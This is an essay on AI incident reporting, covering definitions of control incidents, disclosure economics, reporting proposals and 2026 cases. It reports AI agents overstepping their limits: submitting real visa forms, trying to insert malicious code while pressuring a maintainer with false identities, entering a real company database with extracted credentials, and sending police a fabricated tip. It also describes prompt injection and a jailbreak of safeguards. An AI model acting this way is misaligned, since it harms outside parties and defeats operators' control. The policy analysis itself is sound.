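# The case for AI incident reporting: early warning of dangerous AI capabilities, and the objections

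## What an AI incident report is and what it would warn of

An AI incident report is a notice that an AI system has caused harm, come close to causing harm, or acted seriously outside the limits its operator set. The company that built or runs the system usually sends it to a public authority. Airlines, hospitals and banks have long filed comparable reports, but the practice is new for AI. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the few companies that train them (the developers). Advocates want governments to require developers to report incidents so that officials learn of a danger while they can still act on it.

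In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an event of the sort such a rule might cover. As Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, tells it, a model under test had a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. The practice copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that one, and the department ended up with 20 incomplete visa applications. It processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. (Anthropic did not name the agency that received the practice form, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026); the visa figures came from the State Department.)

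Who should have been told about this episode, and how soon, depends on what one takes the report to be a warning of. The State Department had an obvious claim, since the forms arrived on its site. Because the forms did no damage, one could treat the episode as a fault for Anthropic to fix and tell no one else. But a model that gets round a broken test page by using the real one might do the same on the website of a bank or a hospital. The cause is also probably not unique to Anthropic. Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026) points out that developers train the newest agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to persist until the task is done. If the report is a warning of this wider risk, officials and rival developers also had reason to know within days.

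### Three kinds of warning

The earliest warning a government could receive is a report of a dangerous capability, meaning something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as advanced hacking or help with weapons, whether or not it has done so. Developers test for these capabilities before release. *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Such a warning can come before anyone has been harmed and before the public has used the model. Its weakness is that informed people can disagree about what might happen. When the US government cut off foreign access to two later Anthropic models in June, security executives and researchers signed an open letter arguing that those models had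 no capabilities that other advanced systems lacked.

A near miss is an event that did no serious harm but could foreseeably have done so. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a set of agents a cybersecurity challenge. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The maintainer refused. The institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, but no resulting harm. These figures are a poor guide to how ordinary products behave, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. Still, a near miss provides evidence that a capability test cannot. It shows what an agent attempted against a real person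 and what stopped it, which in this case was one maintainer's judgement. The next maintainer may be less careful, so there is less time to act on this warning than there was with Mythos.

A reportable AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something seriously outside what its operator allowed. Anthropic disclosed a harmful incident in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that during a hacking evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data from a real company, which happened to share its name with the evaluation's fictional target. A report could only help that company with the clean-up, but it could warn others, such as any developer whose own hacking tests might have an unnoticed open connection to the internet.

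The time left to act therefore shrinks as the evidence gets firmer, so it matters which of these events a rule covers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report all three. It puts near misses in the same category as actual harms and lists evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, separately. The Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers exchange safety information, draws a similar line for a different purpose. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), presented at a government workshop in May, places "capabilities of concern" under information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. It defines incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying event. A government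 that adopted this scheme and required only incident reports would get the firm evidence but not the early evidence, unless developers volunteered it. Some have promised to do so. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes a policy under which Anthropic would notify the US government when a model needed protections above a set level.

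### When the AI system is the source

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly on whether harm must have occurred. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes an incident as an event in which someone suffered tangible or intangible harm that can be linked directly to an AI system's behaviour. Twenty unfinished visa forms would hardly meet that definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes events that could have caused harm, so the forms would count if one could say what the harm would have been.

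On 16 October 2026, a week after Anthropic's disclosure, three US agencies took a different approach, defining an incident that doesn't require harm. They were NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), which writes technical standards; the NSA (National Security Agency), an intelligence agency; and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), which coordinates the defence of critical infrastructure against hackers. Their voluntary guidance on training and evaluating advanced agents introduced the term "super intelligence control incident". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the wording follows an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a control incident as one in which an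 agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the explicit or implicit rules, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Nobody outside the developer needs to be affected. The agencies' examples extend beyond computer networks to an agent that moves physical machinery without authority, contacts outsiders or spends money. Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble a control incident, and that seems right, although whether the actions were "significant" is debatable.

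The agencies compare this category with an older one in US law, the cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both. The company whose database Claude Opus 4.7 entered suffered a cybersecurity incident, and Anthropic had something close to a control incident, because it had told the model to attack a different target.

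The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The attempt on the open-source project was a near miss in the everyday sense of almost causing harm. Under the October definition, though, it was probably a full control incident, because the agent's actions had already met that definition by the time the maintainer refused. People who compare counts of near misses from different sources will need to check which definition each source uses.

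"Uninstructed" is the most important word in the definition, and it rules out instructions from an attacker as well as from the operator. Suppose someone hides a command in a web page, and an agent reads the page and then sends private files to a stranger. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The agencies do not count it as a control incident, because the agent followed an instruction, though from the wrong person. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. They exclude these attacks because they point to an intruder and to a hole that defenders can close, which is familiar work for cybersecurity teams. When an agent crosses a boundary unprompted, the fault lies in how the developer trained or confined it, and the same behaviour may turn up wherever that model runs. An official who received both kinds of report mixed together would find it hard to tell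 whether attackers were getting better or models were getting harder to control.

Five months earlier, at the May workshop, the NIST slides *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had proposed a different division, between AI "as the object" of an attack and AI "as the subject" that causes harm. The second category included criminals who use a model to help make a bioweapon. The control incident category excludes them because they give the model its instructions. A regime that collected only control incidents would miss most of what worries people about misuse.

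A security executive makes a related complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He says that the definition leaves out agents that an attacker has hijacked, and that the guidance addresses the laboratories rather than the organisations whose systems their agents end up in. He sells security services to such organisations, but his point about victims is fair, because losing data harms an organisation whether or not an attacker directed the agent. The exclusion does less damage than he suggests, since rules on cybersecurity incidents still apply to hijacked agents. The harder problem is that a developer that finds its agent inside somebody else's system may need weeks of reading logs to learn whether a planted instruction sent it there. If the reporting duty covered only control incidents, the developer would have a reason to wait for the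 answer before reporting. It would be better to require a first notice either way and let the developer report the cause later.

### The parts of a reporting regime

A reporting rule must specify who reports, what triggers a report, the deadline, who receives it, what the recipient may do with it, and who else sees it. For example, CIRCIA, a US cyber law passed in 2022, requires certain operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The requirement was still not in force four years later. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the final rule was awaiting White House review in November 2026, after industry complaints about its scope, cost and overlap with other duties.

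The trigger, or reporting threshold, is the rule that decides which events a developer must report, so it depends on definitions that are hard to settle. It is also tied to who reports and at what stage. The national-security scheme in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would be legally mandatory and apply after deployment. Much of what Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened in its own tests, which a rule of that kind might not cover.

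Reporting deadlines get a lot of attention, perhaps too much, because their effect depends on when they start. Another Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder on 18 July 2026. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, by PJ Media's account. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have cut the 81-day delay by 6 days. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, and only better monitoring could have shortened that part of the delay.

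Kolt and colleagues say the recipient of the reports would need enough information security to keep them safe, the technical competence to understand them, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They describe this combination as a new capacity that governments will have to build. The recipient's powers may range from warning likely targets, which is how CISA describes the use of its cyber reports, to asking for more tests, to ordering a model offline. Harsher powers give a developer more to consider before it puts anything in writing.

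A developer can report an incident confidentially to government, disclose it publicly, or do both, as Anthropic did in the visa case. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It also published an account that named no outside party, because some of them had asked it not to, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Kolt and colleagues propose a scheme between the two, in which commercially sensitive details of how a developer builds its models go to government alone. Information about risks and harms also goes to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own.

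Whether a report is confidential does not depend on whether it is mandatory. Dixon and Frase distinguish mandatory reporting, where the law obliges an organisation to report certain events, from voluntary reporting, where an authority invites reports but cannot require them. They add a third category, citizen reporting, by journalists, watchdogs and the public. The October guidance combines the first two, as developers are to meet their existing legal duties first, then volunteer what they know about control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. Some demands are hard to classify as mandatory or voluntary. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that notification was "not optional", but PJ Media observed that its statement included no penalty for companies that failed to notify.

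### The claim and the objections to it

The strongest case for mandatory reporting starts from developers being the first to learn what their models can do and what they have done. Often nobody else can find out unless they tell. Some remedies need a government, which can warn hospitals and power companies, repair its own systems, bring in weapons experts with security clearances, and tell a second developer that its models may share a fault found in the first one's. A confidential notice is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. On this argument, governments should therefore require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities, near misses and incidents promptly, rather than depend on goodwill. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to make sure it learns of novel harms "not through the news". But even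 if developers do learn first, a report works as a warning only if it arrives early enough and someone competent reads it and can act on it.

Critics raise four main objections. The first is the burden of reporting, which takes up engineers' and lawyers' time and may require a company that answers to several agencies to report the same event several times. The second is legal exposure. A candid report records what failed and when the company knew, and Hoefer notes that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The third is secrecy, since a useful report may contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that an attacker could exploit if the government failed to keep the file safe. The fourth is over-reporting. If the threshold is low and the penalty for not reporting is high, developers will report everything, and officials will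 read the serious reports late or miss them.

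## Why developers know more than governments and may not tell them

Developers know more about their models than governments do, and the argument for a reporting duty starts from this information gap. A developer observes a model over months of training, tests it for dangerous capabilities, and often uses it inside the company before the public can (internal deployment). Most officials first see the finished model, along with whatever documents the developer chose to publish.

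In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Mulani and Whittlestone described a growing gap between what AI developers know and what governments know. AI companies used to publish the computing power and design details of their large models, but OpenAI withheld both when it released GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Mulani and Whittlestone thought that better safety practice might widen the gap further, because a developer that runs more checks before release knows about a new capability for longer before anyone else does. They also describe a "foresight gap", in which the government cannot see advances coming and so makes policy in a hurry, as it did after ChatGPT appeared. Kolt and colleagues give an example from the EU, where early drafts of the AI Act did not address general-purpose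 models.

Governments can learn some of what developers know by testing models themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute does. Mulani and Whittlestone argue that access to a model can't replace reports from its developer. The developer may have run tests that officials lack the expertise to run, some facts about a model can't be learned by using it, and the developer can report before training has finished.

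A developer that knows of a danger also needs a reason to report it. If criminals used its model to shut down a power grid, the grid's customers would suffer most of the loss and would gain most of the benefit from a timely warning, but the developer would bear much of the burden of giving it. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and they expect firms to do too little to prevent it. Kolt and colleagues add that reporting might reveal a developer's commercial secrets, damage its reputation or increase its legal liability. A developer might accept those risks if its competitors did too, but refuse to be the only company with failures on record. Developers do sometimes report anyway, and Anthropic disclosed a good deal in 2026. The theory predicts only that they will report less, and later, than the public would want.

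### When silence gives a firm away

A well-known result in economics suggests the opposite. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller who knows the quality of his goods can profit by keeping quiet about it. In his example, buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can tell them as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples later and hold him to a guarantee. Suppose he says there are at least six. If there were seven, he could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that there are exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

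A seller who tells the whole truth can always get the price that buyers would pay if they knew the quality of his goods. If sellers of several different qualities all made the same vague statement, buyers could not tell them apart and would offer something between the lowest and the highest of these prices. The seller with the best goods would get less than he could by disclosing, so he would disclose. Buyers would then offer the others less, the next-best seller would disclose, and so on until only the worst was left. Economists call this unraveling. It doesn't depend on competition, since Grossman proved it for a monopolist with no long-term relationship with his buyers, a case he chose because it gave the seller the most reason to conceal.

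Milgrom reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), in a setting closer to AI. In his "persuasion game", an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses which facts to reveal to influence a decision-maker, such as a regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator should assume that any withheld facts are very unfavourable to the firm. The firm's best response is to reveal everything.

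If this worked for frontier models, governments could assume the worst about any developer that withheld its test results, and restrict its models accordingly. The developer with the safest model would disclose first to escape suspicion, and the others would follow. A duty to report would then add little to a law against false statements.

### Why developers can stay silent anyway

Unraveling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted his apples. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information. Economists have since made much use of one of its ideas, that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information to disclose.

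The effect is easy to see in Grossman's example. Suppose that half of all sellers have never counted their apples and can't prove it, and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A silent seller may be hiding a poor box or may simply not know what is in it. Buyers will pay for the average content of a silent box, and a seller who has counted will stay silent if he has fewer apples than that. The cut-off *t* is therefore the number that satisfies

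t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100),

which is about 41. Every seller who has counted fewer than 41 apples keeps quiet and gets the price of 41. If only one seller in ten has not counted, the cut-off falls to about 24, so a small amount of doubt still lets the sellers with the worst boxes hide.

Officials are in much the same position as these buyers. A developer that reports nothing about biological weapons may have a safe model, may have found something alarming, or may never have run the test. Even a developer's own staff may not know, as when Anthropic took 72 days to find the invented murder tip. Requiring developers to report what they looked for as well as what they found would partly solve this. The reports that Mulani and Whittlestone propose would fully describe the tests the developer ran, how large the effort was and who took part. Officials could then distinguish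 a developer that had not tested whether its model helps with weapons from one that had tested and found nothing.

Unraveling also requires claims that outsiders can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone with a scale can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist. A developer's claim that its model gives a novice no real help in making a weapon is more like the doctor's. Checking it takes specialists and access to the model, and better prompts might later show it was wrong.

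Unlike the apple seller, a developer also risks harm from disclosure, since a report may expose commercial secrets or invite a lawsuit. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offered a theory of why managers disclose such commercially sensitive information selectively. Apple buyers can also punish a silent seller by paying less, whereas a government with no power over a model's release may have no way to make a silent developer worse off.

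These failures are the best theoretical argument for a legal duty to report, but a legal duty doesn't remove all of them. An official who receives no report still can't tell whether the developer had nothing to report. The duty could even make matters worse by leading developers to find fewer dangers. Kolt and colleagues warn that having to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and Mulani and Whittlestone had the same worry about a voluntary scheme.

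Both proposals therefore include some protection for developers. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest assurances about how the government may use the information. Kolt and colleagues favour a safe harbour, which would shield those who report in good faith from some legal consequences. If reporting became law, they would add penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and independent auditors to help detect it. The penalties would also need to cover failure to test, because otherwise developers worried about legal consequences would still be safest not testing.

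### Four proposals for closing the gap

The written proposals differ mainly in how early developers would report. Reporting would start earliest under the GovAI pilot proposed by Mulani and Whittlestone. Developers of the largest or most general models would voluntarily send the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report", ideally at least a month before training began and again at least a month before release, with updates in between and afterwards. The report would cover computing power as well as test results, because trends in computing power help officials forecast what later models will be able to do. The team reading it could be as small as one policy manager and two technical experts. The government would receive information even when nothing had gone wrong, but a developer with bad news could stop taking part.

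The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, instead based its 2024 case to the UK government on failures of AI systems already in use. In its paper, *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane wrote that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 of these failures since 2014. Some British regulators would collect reports in their own fields, but Shaffer Shane expected them to miss the novel harms of frontier models. The paper recommended that the government start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, asking regulators and experts where the worst gaps are, and building a team that can investigate, perhaps with a pilot database. A department could begin all this quickly. But officials are unlikely to learn much from a faulty benefits decision about an unreleased model that can write malware, so the early-warning value would come mostly from the later steps.

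Kolt and colleagues propose a reporting scheme that covers everything from planned training runs to harms after release. It could begin voluntarily and later become law. Their main contribution is a set of incentives for developers to join. Only developers that contribute reports would receive risk information, and each might pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. Competitors could receive some reports without the developer's name, while the government would know whose they were. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether reports would be due on fixed dates or when a model reaches some level of capability, which is a large gap in a warning system.

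Ortega (2025) sets out the most detailed plan for a legal duty to report in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, published with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Ortega modelled the plan's three phases on US rules for aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens. In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model to the public. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in the argument counts as an incident. In the rapid response phase, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates containment if necessary. In the third phase, "hardening defenses", the agency can investigate the cause, with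 access to the model and the developer's records, and order all relevant developers to improve their security.

Ortega illustrates this with a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to an electricity grid's employees. The event counts as an incident because it weakens the developer's earlier claim that its safeguards would withstand attempts to get round them. Six hours after discovering it, the developer phones the agency, which warns the grid's operator. About three weeks later, the agency starts to investigate how the criminal beat the safeguards, and then requires developers to test new models against the same trick.

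The definition is meant to save time. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega points out that a developer's staff might not know the answer if, say, someone planned to use its model in an attack on a water treatment plant and no water expert was on call. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) illustrates the balance with a company's cybersecurity team. The team misses attacks if its definition is too narrow, wastes time if it is too wide, and loses hours deciding whether an event counts if it is too complicated.

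Ortega concedes that a developer could reduce its reporting by making fewer claims, and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would probably catch most serious events, but it would bring back some of the vagueness that the definition was supposed to remove, because staff would again have to judge what is "unacceptable".

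### How much time and money a warning might save

Two simple calculations show what these schemes would have to achieve. The numbers in both are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that a developer's new model can find and exploit software flaws better than any earlier model, and that rivals or criminals will have an equally capable model in 120 days. The developer takes 60 days to detect the capability and 15 days to report it. The government then needs 30 days to respond by getting hospitals and power companies to protect themselves. The time left to act is

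120 − 60 − 15 − 30 = 15 days.

The defences are ready with 15 days to spare. A day saved at any stage adds a day to this margin, so the stages that matter most are those where the most days could be saved. If a strict law cut the reporting delay to a single day, the margin would rise to 29 days. If the developer detected the capability in half the time, it would rise to 45. The most important number is the 120 days that rivals are assumed to need, which neither the developer nor the government can know. If rivals needed only 90 days, the defences would be 15 days late, and even instant reporting would only bring the margin back to zero.

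This calculation applies to a capability that is dangerous when other people have it, but not to a control incident, where the developer's own model is the source of the danger and there may be no 120 days to begin with.

The second calculation puts a value on the warning. Suppose that there is a 1% chance that the capability leads to a $10 billion loss, that a warning in time would reduce the expected loss by 20%, and that there is a 50% chance that the warning comes in time. Its expected value is

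1% × $10 billion × 20% × 50% = $10 million.

The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the answer, but some are more uncertain than others. Even if the warning were certain to arrive in time, its value would rise only to $20 million. The estimated chance of the disaster could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which would make the warning worth anything from $1 million to $100 million. Much of the disagreement about whether reporting is worth its cost is therefore probably about the chance of the disaster.

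If officials have to read 100 reports to find one warning worth $10 million, and the other 99 are worthless, the scheme pays for itself only if reports cost developers and government a combined total of less than $100,000 each. A developer might keep quiet even about a warning this valuable. Suppose it would bear a tenth of the loss, so that the warning is worth $1 million to it, and reporting would cost it $2 million in legal work and delay. Reporting would leave the developer $1 million worse off, even though society as a whole would gain $8 million.

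### Governments that cannot act and dangers nobody has noticed

If a government cannot act on a warning, the 20% in the second calculation becomes zero and the warning has no value. Kolt and colleagues list weak institutional capacity among the obstacles to their scheme, and Ortega leaves aside whether the agency would have the technical skill to investigate. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early-warning system for the United States, identifies a "defense gap" in which no agency is clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act autonomously.

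The same proposal gives the fullest reply, which borrows from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. A coordinator inside government would receive the reports and pass the noteworthy ones to groups of agencies, each with a designated leader. These agencies could secure vulnerable systems, developers could limit misuse of the model, and companies that rent out computing power could tighten their security. In one of the proposal's scenarios, a developer finds before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government works with AI developers to use that skill to defend critical infrastructure.

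This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, because defenders can often fix a flaw once they know about it. It is less convincing for a model that evades its developer's control. Hospitals and power companies may have nothing to fix, and the most useful response may have to come from the developer. Proponents can fairly say that governments won't hire specialists to read reports that don't exist, and that a small team would learn by doing. Until governments have that expertise, some early warnings would go to people who could do little with them.

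The harder limit is that developers can't report what they haven't noticed. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* observes that new capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and stay undetected for some time, but it assumes adequate tests. Ortega leaves open how developers would find incidents and how actively they should look. Both proposals therefore set aside detection, the longest of the three delays in the illustrative calculation. They do suggest other sources of information. Ortega thinks that consumers and businesses that build on a model might need to report too, while *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* asks developers to accept reports from independent researchers and asks Congress to pay for more government testing. But outsiders can't easily examine a model that is still in internal deployment, so governments would still rely heavily on the developer's own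 monitoring for the earliest warnings.

Proponents' broadest reply is that governments need better evidence even if no single report prevents a disaster. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure lets them act in the meantime while committing them to less than a ban or a detailed technical standard would. What officials learn can then inform stronger rules or show that they aren't needed. Singer and colleagues want government bodies to check what companies disclose, since the companies hold much of the technical expertise.

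That is a good argument for starting with disclosure, provided that officials decide in advance what evidence would lead them to act. Otherwise they can always wait for more. They would also have to interpret the reports carefully, because the developers that search hardest for problems will tend to file the most. An official who only counted reports could conclude that the most careful developer had the most dangerous models.

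## What tests of dangerous capabilities tell governments before harm occurs

Developers and governments use capability evaluations to look for dangerous capabilities. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the danger, such as breaking into a practice network, and score the model on how many it completes. Many developers also set a capability threshold in advance and promise stronger safeguards for models that exceed it.

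DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre, is a simple example. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without being any better at chemistry. Officials can learn little from a score of 67% until someone decides how much help with chemistry is too much.

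A developer can run tests like this while still training a model, so a government can learn about a dangerous capability from the results before there is any near miss or incident to report.

### Two results from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. In one of its tests, "The Last Ones", a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first exploring it to taking it over. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

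By May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That increase is weak evidence of improvement, because two models that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more in ten attempts about a quarter of the time by chance. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence, since the first version never completed it. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that later versions of the same model can change the institute's estimate of what frontier models can do. A government that tests a model once, shortly before launch, could have an out-of-date result within weeks.

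Both networks were easier to attack than most real ones because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The score may therefore overstate the threat to a well-defended company, and the AI Security Institute claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The score may also understate what the model can do, because the testers capped the amount of text it could process and expected it to do better with a higher cap.

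OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model show how a developer uses test results to judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that view the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

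Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Deciding whether this amounted to "many" critical systems still required judgment, and another developer could have decided from the same results that it did not.

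The UK government knew about Mythos Preview first-hand because its own institute ran the tests. It is less clear what any government knew about Astra. Officials could read OpenAI's announcement on 7 August, less than a day after the company reached its conclusion and much sooner than the 15-day reporting delay assumed in the earlier calculation. OpenAI promised that it "will work with relevant government agencies" on testing, but neither of its announcements gives the date of any government briefing or lists the results it shared. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Trump administration had briefed some companies on a review framework that same week, but companies still did not know how to engage the government or how long a review would take.

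### How the US government has tried to get test results

The United States briefly had a compulsory reporting system. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies training the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly for companies that trained models above a set amount of computing power. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so nobody learned how well quarterly reports would have worked as a warning. Astra went from test results to a public announcement within days, and a quarterly schedule looks slow by comparison.

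NIST partly filled the gap through voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and had no provision for informing the public about the testing.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly avoids creating any mandatory licence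 or approval. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after industry complaints, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Trusted partners also get to use the model before the public does and can spend that time fixing their own systems, so the 30 days are more generous than they sound. But the 30 days count back from the first release outside the company. A developer could use a model internally for months without showing it to anyone, although the order lets developers consult the government about models still under development. The definition of a covered model also depends only on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that was unusually good at helping with biological weapons but ordinary at hacking.

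The larger weakness is that developers can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer does so or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the sensitive details collected in federal systems could attract attackers. Agencies finalised the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what participating developers had agreed to hand over.

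Governments can lose access to new models when companies grant it voluntarily. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September 2026 that neither company would let the UK institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The US centre receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It also lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

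In 2024, O'Brien and co-authors proposed a coordinated disclosure scheme that would be more complete than any of these arrangements. One government coordinator would pass reports of dangerous capabilities to the agencies that can prepare defences. The June order sets up something similar for software flaws, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA that checks reported flaws and organises repairs. The order creates no such office for findings about the models themselves, so a developer that found its model could help someone make a nerve agent would have to work out whom to call.

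### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration acted on what it believed was a dangerous capability. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, released to the public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours before launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

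Within three days of the launch, officials learned that researchers at Amazon had at least partly succeeded in getting round Fable's safeguards. Their technique (a jailbreak) led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. People disagree about how much this mattered. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic denied this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its own tests found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

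If Anthropic is right, officials mistook evidence of a weakness in a safeguard for evidence of a dangerous capability. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it did describe its comparison, whereas the government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Anthropic, government testers had also examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

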